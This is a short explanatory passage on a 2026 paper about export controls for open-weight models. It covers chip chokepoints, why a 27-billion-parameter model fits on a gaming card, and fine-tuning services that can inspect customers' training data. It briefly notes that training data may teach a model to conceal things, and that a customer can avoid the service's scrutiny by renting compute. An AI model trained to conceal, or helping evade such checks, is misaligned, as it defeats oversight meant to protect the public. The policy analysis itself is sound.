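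Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Large clusters of chips are a plausible chokepoint, but small fine-tuning projects don't need them. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, often with room for an adapter. The owner of such a card doesn't need a cloud provider.

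A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is better placed to spot dangerous projects because it sees the training examples, even when the model is open. If the examples teach a model to conceal something, the company could ask the customer what they are for. A safety researcher could easily explain, but a customer who didn't want to answer could rent a chip for \$3 an hour and fine-tune the model without the service.
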